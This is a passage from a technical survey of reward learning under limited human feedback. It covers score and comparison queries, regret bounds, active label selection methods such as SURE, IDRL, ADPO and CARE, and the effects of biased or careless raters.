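Kong and Yang avoid that problem by changing what the agent maximises. If a manoeuvre gets the answer "good" 60% of the time, its average reward in the model of Efroni and colleagues is 0.6. Kong and Yang set it to 1, the same as for a manoeuvre that gets "good" 99% of the time. This makes sense if the answers differ only because some are mistaken about a fact, such as whether a robot completed a backflip, but less sense if 60% means the manoeuvre was only fairly good.

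Borderline cases also require more labels. Reducing the margin Δ from 0.3 to 0.05 multiplies the number of labels by 36, and the assumption fails if the person is completely undecided about even one manoeuvre. The method also works with grades 0, 1/n, 2/n, …, 1, but finer grades force a smaller margin. The average grade for each action must be more than Δ from the halfway points between grades, so Δ must be below 1/(2n). On a scale from 0 to 10 (n = 10), Δ is below 0.05 and 1/Δ² is above 400.

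The agent doesn't need to know the margin beforehand. It can start with a guess of 1/2 and halve it until the fitted model puts no recorded step too close to the borderline. This search adds only a logarithmic factor. The test is reversed in the printed algorithm, but the explanation next to it is correct.

Kong and Yang also give a version of the assumption that allows rare borderline cases, but the bound then depends on ε again. Even under the most favourable form of this version, the bound grows as 1/ε⁴, so halving the error takes 16 times as many labels.

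The bound also grows with the square of dim, which limits its usefulness. Suppose the rewards of all 40 combinations of state and action in the example are unrelated, so dim is 40. The formula then gives about 356,000 labels for a margin of 0.3. It is simpler to ask 54 times about each of the 800 combinations of state, action and step, and take the majority answer. This uses about 43,000 labels and, by a standard bound on coin tosses, gets all 800 right with 95% probability. The theorem therefore helps only if a few features describe the reward.

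In simulations with two steps per episode, five features and a margin of 0.05, the agent needed about 70 labels to get within 0.02 of the best policy, compared with about 200 when it picked recorded steps at random. The formula gives 20,000, ignoring constant factors. The number of labels did depend on the target accuracy in these simulations, rising to about 150 for an error of 0.01, because an agent can have a fairly good policy before it gets every reward right. With 100 labels, the average error was 0.05 for a margin of 0.02 and 0.005 for a margin of 0.1.

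The same labelling method works on recordings somebody else made, with the same limit on the number of labels. The quality of the final policy then also depends on how often the recordings include the states and actions the best policy would use.

### Picking states from a fixed dataset

*Which Rewards Matter?* (Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) studies such fixed recordings with a hard limit on labels. The learner chooses B states and receives the reward for every recorded action in those states. All other rewards are set to zero, and Q-learning, a standard algorithm, learns a policy from the data. No reward model fills in the missing values, so a label helps only in the state where it was collected.

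They compare several simple ways to choose the states:

- **Visitation.** The learner favours states that appear often in the recordings. In an on-policy variant, it favours states that its current policy would visit often.
- **Uniform.** It picks states at random, with equal probability.
- **Guided.** It mixes frequent states with states that lead directly to the one with the highest estimated value. It gives more weight to the latter as labels accumulate and its estimates improve.

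The table shows the average return in four small problems when 30% of the states are labeled. The last column shows the return for the best possible choice of that 30%.

| Problem | Visitation | Visitation, on-policy | Guided | Uniform | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph | 5.9 | 5.7 | 5.8 | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Tree | 11.8 | 12.6 | 12.8 | 10.3 | 17.7 |
| CliffWalk | −462 | −93 | −370 | −1,275 | −84 |
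| TwoRooms | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

None of the simple rules works best everywhere. In TwoRooms, the agent has to pass through a doorway that is rare in the recordings, so rules that favour frequent states tend to miss it. In CliffWalk, random choice does very badly, probably because an unlabelled cliff edge has a reward of zero and so looks harmless. Chaudhari and colleagues also tested the rules on simplified versions of four Atari games, and again the best rule varied. Once the budget was large, the guided rule did well in 80% of the domains.

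The last column shows the return a better choice of states could achieve. In TwoRooms, labelling the best 10% of states gives the maximum return of 1.0. For example, if a problem has a single rewarding goal, labelling the goal is enough, because zero is the correct reward everywhere else.

Finding the best set of states to label is much harder. With 50 states and 25 labels, there are about 10¹⁴ possible sets. Testing them all at 2,000 a minute would take about 120,000 years. (Chaudhari and colleagues estimate about one million years, which is roughly eight times too high.) Another method adds one state at a time, always choosing the one that improves the policy most. It requires only 950 tests and came close to the best choice in their experiments. But each test needs the true average return of a newly trained policy. If people have to judge that return, the tests would take far more human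 effort than the 25 labels. The method is more practical when the chosen states can be reused, and they did work well on new recordings of the same problem.

The best sets included states along the best routes and, when actions had random results, nearby states that help the agent get back on course. They also included traps and other states with large penalties, even when the budget was small.

### When the most uncertain state doesn't matter

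A learner that keeps its labels can fit a reward model to them and use it to predict the missing rewards. However, always labeling the steps with the most uncertain predictions can waste the whole query budget.

Suppose a robot starts in a lobby and has ten steps. It can reach its desk in one step, through either a hall or a courtyard, and then earns 1 for each of the nine steps it spends there. It can also enter a storeroom off the lobby, which earns an unknown reward of at most 1, but coming back out earns nothing. A visit therefore uses two steps that would have earned 2 at the desk, so the robot should never go in, whatever the reward is.

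The robot learns from recordings and can't correct its mistakes later, so it plans cautiously. It values each place at the average of that place's n labels minus 1/√(n + 1), or at zero if that is negative.

| Place | Labels | Average label | Uncertainty | Cautious value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courtyard | 99 | 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Hall | 3 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Storeroom | 0 | – | 1.00 | 0 |

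The robot goes through the courtyard and loses 0.3 per trip if the averages are right. Suppose it can have three more labels. If it always labels the most uncertain place, all three go to the storeroom and its route stays the same. If it labels the hall three times and the hall's average stays at 0.9, the hall's cautious value rises to 0.52 and the robot switches to the better route.

Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this mistake by comparing whole policies. Their method, IDRL, was designed for an agent that can still interact with its environment cheaply, and it keeps a probability distribution over possible reward functions. For each query, the agent does the following:

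1. It draws several reward functions from this distribution and finds a good policy for each.
2. It picks the two policies whose difference in value is most uncertain.
3. It asks the question that should tell it most about that difference.

In the example, the candidate policies go through either the hall or the courtyard, and none enters the storeroom. The difference between them depends only on the rewards of the hall and the courtyard. The hall's reward is more uncertain, so the agent asks about it.

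Lindner and colleagues illustrate the idea with a robot that collects food for a person whose tastes it doesn't know. It has four moves and two plausible routes. Both routes pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the choice depends only on the apple and the corn, and the robot needs two ratings instead of four. If the uncertainty about each rating is independent and has a variance of 1, the difference in value between the routes has a variance of 2. An exact rating of the apple reduces this to 1, while a rating of the cherry leaves it at 2. Similarly, labels for steps an agent can't avoid don't help it choose.

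### Splitting the loss in two

*Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* applies similar reasoning to fixed recordings. The learner labels B steps, fits a linear reward model to them and uses it to estimate the other rewards. It then runs an offline algorithm, which learns a policy from recordings alone. Both the reward model and the offline algorithm are cautious.

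A list of d numbers, φ, describes each combination of state and action. The model's uncertainty about it is σ = √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), the same measure as in CBM-OFUL, with the matrix Λ built from the labelled steps. The cautious reward is the model's prediction minus ασ, or zero if that is negative, where α sets the width of the confidence interval. With high probability, it is never above the true reward and at most 2ασ below it. The final policy's loss is then at most

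Γ + (2α/(1 − γ)) · √(average of σ² over the steps of the best policy).

The first term, Γ, depends only on the recorded transitions, so labels can't reduce it. The second term depends on the labels. Here γ is the discount factor.

The proof adds up three effects:

- The cautious rewards make the best policy look worse than it is, by at most 2ασ at each step it takes.
- The offline algorithm may not find the best policy for the cautious rewards, which costs at most Γ.
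- The policy it does find is at least as good as it looks, because the cautious rewards are never too high.

Uncertainty therefore matters only in the states the best policy visits. Caution makes other unfamiliar states look worse than they are, but this doesn't affect the best policy. An optimistic learner with no labels left would not be protected from uncertainty about those other states.

If the learner knew which steps the best policy takes, it could label whatever reduced their average σ² most. For a candidate with description φ, the reduction is

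φᵀΛ⁻¹ΣΛ⁻¹φ / (1 + σ²),

where Σ is the average of φφᵀ over the best policy's steps. In the robot example, this is zero for the storeroom.

The learner doesn't know the best policy's path, so it has to use some other distribution of recorded steps in its place. Suppose it keeps this distribution fixed and always picks the label with the largest reduction. If F is the average σ² under the distribution, each label reduces it by at least F²/(2r), where r is the number of independent directions in the descriptions φ. After B labels, F is at most 2r/B. The second term of the loss is then at most

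(2α/(1 − γ)) · √(2κr/B),

which shrinks as 1/√B, apart from a slowly growing logarithm in α. The factor κ measures how poorly the chosen distribution covers the directions that the best policy uses. If the recordings miss one of these directions entirely, κ is infinite and no choice of labels can make up for the gap.

### The SURE score

The paper's practical method is SURE, short for successor-guided uncertainty reduction. It labels the steps with the highest score

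ρ · σ²/(1 + σ²).

The second factor is high when the reward is uncertain. The first factor, ρ, is an estimate of how relevant the step is. To compute it, the learner does the following:

1. It learns a policy from the current reward model.
2. It takes the recorded steps with the highest estimated values as targets.
3. For every unlabelled step, it estimates how much the current policy, starting from there, would go on to visit places similar to the targets.
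4. It turns these estimates into a probability distribution, and mixes 90% of it with 10% of the distribution of the unlabelled recordings, in case its value estimates are wrong.

The 1/√B rate doesn't directly apply to SURE, because ρ changes as labels arrive and the score only approximates the exact reduction.

A state can also lead to valuable places even if a good policy would not visit it. In the robot example, σ²/(1 + σ²) is 0.5 for the storeroom and 0.2 for the hall, so SURE labels the hall first only if the hall's ρ is more than 2.5 times the storeroom's. The robot can walk back out of the storeroom and reach the desk two steps later than it would from the hall. Unless later rewards are heavily discounted, the storeroom's ρ is therefore nearly as high as the hall's, and SURE would label the storeroom first. It would label the hall first if the storeroom door locked behind the robot,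 since the robot could then never reach the desk. IDRL would avoid labeling the storeroom first in either case, but it needs reliable estimates of how policies differ in value.

### How many labels SURE needs

The first experiments used small problems with 4,096 recorded steps each, in which the reward and the transitions were linear in eight known features. SURE needed 12 labels to reach 95% of the return that the learner achieved with every reward labelled. Random selection needed 36 labels in the problem with 32 states and 132 in the problem with 48. Replacing SURE's score with the exact reduction didn't change the number of labels needed. The theory can't explain such a small number, because with eight directions and 12 labels it only limits the average σ² to 16/12, and σ² is never above 1 anyway.

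The larger experiments used two simulated mazes and HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The features were learned from data, so the theory's assumptions may not hold. The paper reports the number of labels as a percentage of the distinct recorded states. The table converts these percentages into the approximate number of labels needed to reach 95% of the return with full labelling.

| Selection rule | Medium maze (2 million steps) | Large maze (4 million steps) | HalfCheetah (200,000 steps) |
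|---|---|---|---|
| SURE | 4,000 | 6,000 | 1,400 |
| IDRL, adapted to recordings | 6,400 | 26,000 | 12,400 |
| Relevance only (ρ) | 29,000 | 100,000 | 8,200 |
| Uncertainty only | 39,000 | 112,000 | 5,000 |
| Random | 45,000 | 115,000 | 14,100 |

In the mazes, labelling the most uncertain steps was only slightly better than choosing at random, as the storeroom example would suggest. In HalfCheetah it was the best rule after SURE. Good behaviour is harder to locate from a few labels there, which makes both ρ and IDRL's comparisons between policies less reliable. SURE needed the fewest labels in all three tasks, so the storeroom problem doesn't seem to have hurt it much in these tests. It also needed 4 to 14 times fewer labels than random selection when the researchers replaced the offline algorithm with two others.

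SURE has to retrain its policy after every batch of 64 labels. To reach 90% of the full return in the large maze, it used about 20 times as much computation as random selection but only about one-thirtieth as many labels. This is a good trade if a person provides the labels, but in these experiments they came from the simulator, which can provide any number for free.

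## Asking for comparisons or for the best action

An agent can also ask a person to compare two options or name the best action, rather than give a score. A passenger who can't decide whether a trip deserves a 6 or a 7 may still know which of two trips was better, and a driving instructor can name the right manoeuvre without grading any. These answers also take a person's time, so the agent can still ask for only a limited number.

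### How comparisons depend on rewards

The usual model assumes that each behaviour has a reward, and that a person is more likely to prefer the behaviour with the higher one:

P(the person prefers a to b) = μ(r(a) − r(b)).

Here μ is the logistic function, the same S-shaped curve as in the model of thumbs-up ratings. This is the Bradley–Terry–Luce model. If two trips are equally good, the person picks each with probability 50%. The person picks a trip that is one point better 73% of the time, and one that is three points better 95% of the time.

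The result of a comparison depends only on the difference between two trips' total rewards, so it can't show whether both trips are good or both are bad. But comparisons avoid the problem that thumbs have with very good trips. If the totals are 20 and 19, about five comparisons are enough to learn the difference to within one point, whereas learning a single total that accurately took about 485 million thumbs.

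### The same law for comparisons

Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries*, study a bandit problem in which the agent sees a context, plays two actions and may ask an expert which was better. The agent never sees a reward, and its regret includes the losses from both actions. They prove that any agent whose regret is at most of order √A × T^(1−β) on every problem needs at least order T^(2β) comparisons on some problem.

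The regret again follows the T/√B law. If the number of comparisons is B = T^(2β), then T^β = √B, and the regret √A × T^(1−β) equals T√(A/B), the same as for score queries. With 4 arms and 10,000 rounds, a regret of 1,000 requires T^β = 20, or 400 comparisons.

The proof begins with an agent that asks for scores. Like the proof of the earlier lower bound, it raises one arm's average reward to make that arm the best. Here the arm starts Δ below the best arm and is raised by 2Δ. An agent with low regret both before and after the change has to query the arm on the order of 1/Δ² times. The same holds for every worse arm, so setting Δ proportional to √A × T^(−β) gives a total of order T^(2β) queries.

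The lower bound carries over to comparisons because an agent that sees scores can simulate an expert who compares. To compare arms a and b, the agent plays them in consecutive rounds and declares the one with the higher score the winner, tossing a coin if they tie. For rewards of 0 or 1, a then wins with probability (r(a) − r(b) + 1)/2, which is a preference model that is linear in the reward difference rather than logistic. Each simulated comparison uses two scores, so under this model an algorithm needs at least half as many comparisons as the bound requires scores. Otherwise, the agent could run the algorithm on simulated comparisons and use fewer scores than the bound allows.

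As with score queries, the bound describes growth but doesn't give realistic numbers. In the example, the proof's gap of 40√A × T^(−β) would be 4, but rewards between 0 and 1 can differ by at most 1.

Sekhari and colleagues also give an algorithm, AURORA, that needs fewer comparisons on easy problems. In each round, the agent finds the actions that are best under at least one plausible preference function. If there is only one, it plays that action without asking. If the best action beats every other by at least Δ in every context, the number of comparisons is at most of order A³dim²/Δ², up to logarithmic factors, where dim is the eluder dimension of the possible preference functions. Without such a gap, the agent may ask in every round, and its regret is of order √(AT).

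### Learning more than the expert does

For longer episodes, Sekhari and colleagues run a separate copy of AURORA for each step. The expert compares two actions by the total reward that would follow if the expert took over afterwards. An agent that learns from these comparisons can outperform the expert.

In the truck example, suppose the expert always stays in lane behind the truck and earns 1.0. When asked to compare the two first moves, the expert has to consider what would happen after pulling out, which is worth 1.12, and so tends to prefer pulling out despite never doing it. From these comparisons, the agent can learn to pull out and earn 0.12 more per trip than the expert, whereas an agent that copied the expert's actions would stay behind the truck. Learning this takes many comparisons, though, because under the logistic model the expert gives the right answer only 53% of the time.

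### Comparing whole episodes

*Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (Wu and Sun, 2023) studies comparisons between whole episodes. In each of T rounds, the agent runs two episodes and may ask which was better. The rewards and transition probabilities are both linear in d known features of each state-action pair.

Earlier algorithms with comparable regret guarantees had to search through sets of policies, which is infeasible even with few states. As with trajectory feedback, an optimistic bonus for whole episodes would prevent the agent from planning backwards, so Wu and Sun use random noise instead. In each round of their algorithm, PR-LSVI, the agent does the following:

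1. It finds the reward weights that best explain all the comparisons so far.
2. It adds random noise to these weights, with more noise in directions that its comparisons have told it little about.
3. It plans backwards from the last step using the noisy rewards. It also adds noise to its estimates of the next state's value, and where it knows very little about a state and action, it uses the highest possible value instead.
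4. It runs one episode with the resulting policy and one with the policy from the previous round.
5. It considers two sets of reward weights drawn at random as in step 2, and works out how much they disagree, on average, about the difference between the two episodes. It asks for a comparison if this average is above a threshold ε.

With the logistic model, the running time is polynomial in d, H and the number of actions.

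The test in step 5 is a width test like the one in CBM-OFUL. For normally distributed noise of scale σ, the average disagreement is about 1.13σ times the uncertainty √(xᵀΣ⁻¹x), where x is the difference between the two episodes' total features and Σ is built from the pairs already compared. Anything the two episodes have in common cancels out of x. So if two trips differ at just one junction, the agent asks for a comparison only if it is unsure about that junction, even if it knows little about the rest of the route.

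Using the previous policy for the second episode keeps the comparisons informative. If both episodes came from the same policy, they would become more and more alike as the agent settled on a fixed way of driving. The proof also requires a policy that doesn't depend on the current round's noise, and the previous policy meets this requirement.

### What PR-LSVI guarantees

With high probability, and up to logarithmic factors, Wu and Sun bound the regret by

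εT√d + d³H^(5/2)γ√T + d^(17/2)H^(11/2)γ³,

and the number of comparisons by d⁴γ⁴/ε². The number γ is √(κ + W²), where W limits the size of the reward weights and κ is again the inverse of the curve's smallest slope.

A lower threshold ε reduces regret but leads to more comparisons. If the designer sets ε = T^(−β), with β between 0 and 1/2, regret grows as T^(1−β) and the number of comparisons as T^(2β). These rates match the lower bound of Sekhari and colleagues, so no algorithm can improve the trade-off as T grows. The table gives values for a million rounds and leaves out all factors other than T.

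| β | Threshold ε | Comparisons | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.032 | 1,000 | 31,600 |
| 1/3 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1/2 | 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

The other factors are very large. With 10 states and 4 actions, d is 40 if every state-action pair has its own feature. For episodes of 20 steps, the last term of the regret bound is about 6 × 10²⁰ even if γ is only 1. With two episodes per round, the total regret over a million rounds is at most 40 million. Wu and Sun acknowledge that the dependence on d and H may be loose.

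The bound is also large because of the factor κ, which is about 485 million for the logistic curve when total rewards can differ by 20. κ is this large because the bound must cover comparisons between a perfect trip and a terrible one. The outcome of such a comparison is almost certain, so it reveals little about the size of the difference. An agent that has learned to drive fairly well mostly compares trips of similar quality, where the curve is steep, so the bound probably overstates the difficulty.

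### Fewer labels for language models

Developers of language models train them on comparisons between answers to the same prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* treats this training as a bandit problem in which the prompt is the context and the answers are the actions. Its theoretical algorithm, APPO, picks one answer at random as a baseline. It then finds the answer with the highest optimistic estimate of advantage over the baseline, and requests a comparison of the two only if the uncertainty about the pair exceeds a threshold Γ.

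The designer sets Γ to about Δ/√d, where Δ is the smallest gap between a best answer and any worse one. The confidence interval for the difference between two answers is about √d times as wide as the uncertainty, so it is narrower than Δ whenever the agent doesn't ask for a comparison. A worse answer can't look best under such a narrow interval, so the agent incurs regret only in the rounds when it asks. There are at most about d²/Δ² of these rounds, and the total regret is of order d²/Δ, however long the agent runs.

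This constant regret is possible because the regret doesn't include the random baseline answer, on the grounds that users pick the better of the answers they see, and because the designer is assumed to know Δ. Sekhari and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons, like the number of score queries, must keep growing with ln T for an agent to have low regret on every problem. APPO avoids this growth because the designer sets it up for one particular gap. On a problem with a smaller gap, it could stop asking too early and keep giving a slightly worse answer.

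The practical version, ADPO, builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The language model itself implies a reward for each answer, based on how much more likely the answer has become since training on comparisons began. For each pair, ADPO does the following:

1. It calculates the difference between the implied rewards of the two answers.
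2. If the difference is below a threshold, it asks for a preference label, which says which answer is better.
3. Otherwise, it assumes that the answer with the higher implied reward is better, and trains on this pseudo-label.

The inequality in the printed rule is reversed, but the explanation and results fit the version given here. With the main experiment's threshold of 1.5, ADPO makes a query whenever the model gives its favoured answer less than an 82% chance of winning.

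The experiment used a model with 7 billion parameters and about 62,000 pairs of answers. The table shows its scores on six standard tests.

| Training | Labels | Average | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | Average of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 57.3 | 40.4 | 27.9 | 68.9 |
| DPO, part of the data | 35,700 | 58.6 | 41.4 | 30.2 | 70.0 |
| DPO, all the data | 62,000 | 58.7 | 41.9 | 29.7 | 70.1 |
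| ADPO, threshold 1.5 | 32,000 | 59.0 | 45.5 | 28.5 | 70.0 |
| ADPO, threshold 1.0 | 16,000 | 58.1 | 48.4 | 20.4 | 70.0 |

ADPO used about half as many labels as DPO and had a slightly higher average score. The whole advantage comes from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Without that test, DPO trained on all the data is ahead by 0.3 points. Reducing the labels to 16,000 raised the TruthfulQA score further but left the model worse at GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, than it was before training.

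In this experiment, ADPO seems to have needed fewer labels because it used pseudo-labels, not because it chose which pairs to label. When it ignored the pairs it was confident about instead of pseudo-labeling them, it scored 58.4 to 58.5 with 38,000 to 43,000 labels. DPO, which doesn't select pairs, scored slightly higher with 35,700 labels. APPO doesn't use pseudo-labels, so its theory can't explain the result.

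### Asking what to do

A person can also tell the agent which action to take. *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* gives the example of a platform that must decide whether to flag each new post as harmful. An algorithm makes most decisions, but the platform can ask an expert about B posts. The expert reveals the best action for each of these posts before the platform acts on it.

Regret again compares the agent with the best single action over all rounds, and an adversary may set the losses in advance. The table shows the best achievable order of regret over 10,000 rounds, omitting constants and logarithms. For comparison, it also covers queries that reveal the losses of all actions after the agent has acted.

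| Queries B | Losses only: T/√B | Best action, losses seen only when asking: min{T/√B, T²/B²} | Best action, losses always seen: min{√T, T/B} |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 400 | 500 | 500 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 316 | 100 | 10 |
| 4,000 | 158 | 6 | 2.5 |

If the agent sees losses only when it asks, best-action queries have an advantage only above about T^(2/3) queries, or 464 here. Beyond that point, regret falls much faster with each added query than under the T/√B law.

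Best-action queries can reduce regret so much because they let the agent do better than the best fixed action, the benchmark for regret. Suppose a news site has two headlines, and each visitor would click each one with probability 1/2, independently. Always showing the same headline gets 0.5 clicks per visitor on average. If the site learns beforehand which headline the visitor would click, it gets 0.75, because only a quarter of visitors would click neither. Each query therefore reduces regret by 0.25 on average, and 400 queries reduce it by 100.

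The proof shows that this gain is largest on the problems that are hardest to learn. Let G be the extra reward from choosing the best action in every round, compared with always choosing the best single action. When the agent always sees the losses, the calculation is roughly as follows:

- Without queries, the weighting algorithm that Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi describe has regret of about ηG + ln A/η, where η is its speed of learning.
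- Asking in B random rounds wins back a share B/T of G.
- If η = B/T, the two terms with G cancel. The remaining regret is T ln A/B.

If the agent sees losses only when it asks, each observed loss has to count T/B times. The term ηG then becomes ηGT/B, so the designer has to set η to B²/T² for the terms to cancel, which leaves T² ln A/B².

### When the best action is not worth knowing

In these results, the agent learns the losses of all the actions at once. Bacchiocchi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Armed Bandits With Best-Action Queries*, consider an agent that always sees the reward of the arm it plays, but never those of the other arms. If the arms' rewards are independent of each other and their averages are fixed, the best achievable regret is of order

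min{AT/B, √(A(T − B))},

up to logarithmic factors. A very simple strategy achieves it. The agent uses all its queries in the first B rounds, forgets what it saw, and then runs a version of UCB whose intervals depend on the variance of each arm's rewards.

The strategy works because high-variance rewards make learning slow but queries valuable. If a worse arm has variance σ² and gap Δ, the agent loses at most about (σ²/Δ + 1) ln T by playing it. Each query gains back at least (σ² − Δ)/(2A) because of that arm, when this quantity is positive. If the variance is low, the agent gains little from its queries but also loses little while learning.

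This no longer holds when the rewards of different arms are correlated. Bacchiocchi and colleagues prove that regret is then at least of order √(T − B) on some problem, even with only two arms. An adversary who sets the rewards can cause at least as much regret. With 2 arms, 10,000 rounds and 2,000 queries, regret is on the order of 10 for independent rewards and 126 for correlated rewards, compared with 141 for an agent with no queries.

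The difficulty is like choosing between two motorway lanes in the same traffic. Travel times vary widely from day to day, but on any given day the lanes take almost the same time, so knowing today's faster lane saves only a few seconds. It also doesn't show which lane is faster on average, because in the construction each lane is faster on half of the days, and the faster lane's time has the same distribution whichever lane is better overall. The agent can learn the better lane only from ordinary trips, where the daily variation hides the small difference. If it could see both lanes' times every day, the variation would cancel and the difference would soon show.

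### When a mistake can't be undone

All these methods let the agent make mistakes and do better later, but a surgical robot or a car on a real road may not be able to recover from a mistake. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* gives the example of a choice between two unknown actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can't find out which is which without risking permanently low reward.

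In this model, the agent has a single run of T steps and is never reset to the starting state. At any step it can ask a mentor, who shows the action they would take in the current state. The agent never sees a reward. Its regret is the total reward the mentor would earn from the same starting state minus the total the agent earns. If the agent crashes at step 10, the regret includes all the reward the mentor would have earned after that step.

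The agent needs a way to apply the mentor's answers to states it hasn't seen. The key assumption is that an action the mentor takes in one state is almost as safe in a similar state. More precisely, using the mentor's action from a state at distance x changes the probabilities of the next state by at most Lx, for some constant L. At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It predicts what the mentor would do, based on earlier answers.
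2. It looks for similar states where it asked for help and the mentor took the predicted action. If none lies within a distance ε, it asks the mentor and copies the answer.
3. Otherwise, it takes the predicted action. With a small probability it also asks the mentor, to improve later predictions.

A wrong prediction changes what happens next by at most Lε, because the mentor took the predicted action in a state at most ε away.

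If n numbers describe each state, both the regret and the number of requests are of order

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

apart from logarithms and factors that don't depend on T. For n = 2 and a million steps, this is 100,000. The agent sets ε to 0.01 and makes about 10 wrong predictions in familiar states. Each adds about 0.01 to the probability of a disaster, or 0.1 in total. A disaster can cost up to a million, so the expected loss is about 100,000.

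The share of steps on which the agent asks for help therefore goes to zero, and so does its average loss per step compared with the mentor. The agent becomes self-sufficient very slowly if states are complicated, because it has to ask for help in every region of the state space. With 10 numbers per state, the same formula gives about 534,000 requests in a million steps. Earlier recordings of the mentor could reduce this number.

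The guarantee also requires the agent to measure distances between states perfectly, which amounts to always knowing when a situation is unfamiliar. Nobody can yet build a detector that reliable. The mentor's behaviour must also come from a known, sufficiently simple class of policies. The mentor doesn't have to be optimal, but the guarantee is only that the agent will do nearly as well as the mentor, so an agent with a reckless mentor may learn to be reckless too.

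## What the results mean for scarce human evaluation

Most guarantees so far assume that each answer to a reward query is a random draw around a fixed, correct average. A simulator can meet this condition, but people get tired and sometimes share the same misconceptions. The theory's value for human evaluation depends on how far people depart from its assumptions and how many answers training needs in practice.

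### An hour of human time

The best-known evidence that a few human answers can be enough predates the budget model. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents on simulated robots and Atari games without showing them any score. People compared pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's behaviour. Neural networks learned to predict rewards from these comparisons, and the agent practised on the predicted rewards while people compared newer clips.

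With 700 comparisons, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the robot tasks. Results on the Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons, were mixed. A simulated robot also learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour, though nobody had written a reward function for backflips. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions. That is well below the 10% of episodes that Amodei and colleagues had proposed for a first test a year earlier.

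Worst-case bounds for unrelated rewards can't explain such small numbers. The networks generalised from the clips people saw to similar unseen clips, as in a linear bandit. The choice of queries probably contributed less. The agent queried the pairs of clips for which the predictions of several reward networks varied most, and in some tasks this worked worse than picking pairs at random.

### Label needs in current training

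Developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models to reason, using problems with known answers. These answers serve as the labels, and several methods need only a fraction of them. With 10% of the labels, *TraPO* (2025) came close to the results of full labelling and *GeoMin* (2026) exceeded them. *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels* (2026) used a few labelled examples to train a small classifier that judges the model's reasoning, and matched the results of training on 10 to 15 times as many labels.

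These methods also learn from unlabelled problems. A common substitute for a label is a majority vote, which rewards a model for giving its most frequent answer. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, found that without any true labels, accuracy improved at first and then collapsed, because the model kept learning from its own wrong majorities and produced more of them.

Wang and colleagues' method, CARE, requests the correct answers to 20% of the problems, looking for those where the majority vote would mislead the model most. The training method subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Wang and colleagues measure the distance between the lists of these values under the true label and under the majority vote.

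Suppose a model gives eight answers to a problem, and five agree on the same wrong answer. The distance is about 5.3 if two of the other answers are correct and 2.8 if none is. A label is therefore more useful on a problem that the model sometimes solves. CARE can't calculate the distance before it has the label, so it uses a small network trained on earlier labels to predict it. It discards problems whose majority vote looks unreliable if it doesn't have enough queries left to label them.

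CARE substantially narrowed the gap to full labelling. In a preliminary test, using the true distance to choose which examples to label prevented the collapse, while random choice and other simple rules did not. The choice clearly mattered here, unlike in the ADPO experiment, where most of the saving seemed to come from pseudo-labels.

*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes training a small language model on some of the human preference comparisons and using it to label the rest, with more weight given to its confident labels. With human labels on 30% of the data, this method beat training with human labels on all of it.

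The largest reported reduction in comparisons comes from Google DeepMind. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter language model. The model wrote sixteen answers to each prompt, and the algorithm requested a comparison of the pair that 100 small reward networks disagreed about most. It updated the model after every 64 comparisons. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the algorithm matched a standard method that collected 200,000 before training the model. Both the frequent updates and the choice of pairs contributed.

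Asghari and colleagues expect a million comparisons to be as useful as a billion with the standard method, but this projection extrapolates the standard method's results to 5,000 times as many comparisons as they tested. The comparisons were also simulated, using the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, by a larger model trained on human choices, which also judged the final answers. Real raters are harder to learn from than these simulated raters, which fit the theory's assumptions exactly, or the correct answers to maths problems, which nearly fit them.

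### Biased raters

A bias that is the same for every action does no harm. If a rater adds 0.1 to every grade, each 20-step trip gains 2 points and the best policy stays the best. Bias becomes a problem when a rater overrates some actions more than others.

Suppose arm 1 is worth 0.6 and arm 2 is worth 0.5, but the rater consistently overrates arm 2 by 0.15. More queries narrow arm 2's confidence interval around 0.65 until it excludes the true value, 0.5. Arm 1 still has the higher average about 24% of the time with 100 grades per arm, but almost never with 5,000. The agent then chooses arm 2 in nearly every round and loses 0.1 each time, so its regret grows in proportion to T however large the budget is.

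The guarantees for UCB, CBM and the other optimistic methods fail here because they depend on intervals that contain the true averages. If each bias is at most β in either direction, the agent can lose up to 2β per round on top of the ordinary regret.

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) collects evidence of such biases. In one study it cites, raters missed over half of the critical errors in summaries written by a language model, even with unlimited time. Raters can also make the same mistakes. For example, raters who have to check that a text meets certain constraints may all come to prefer evasive answers.

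Shared mistakes limit the benefit of asking more people. If the errors of any two raters have a correlation of 0.2, the average of a thousand raters is only about as accurate as the average of five independent ones.

Careless mistakes are less serious if they are independent. Christiano and colleagues assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, because people make some mistakes however obvious the answer is. At that rate, the agent needs about 23% more comparisons to detect a small difference. Leaving random answers out of the model can do more damage. The plain logistic model gives a wrong answer about two trips whose total rewards differ by 20 a probability of two in a billion, so one mistake can badly distort the fitted rewards.

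### Grading one step at a time

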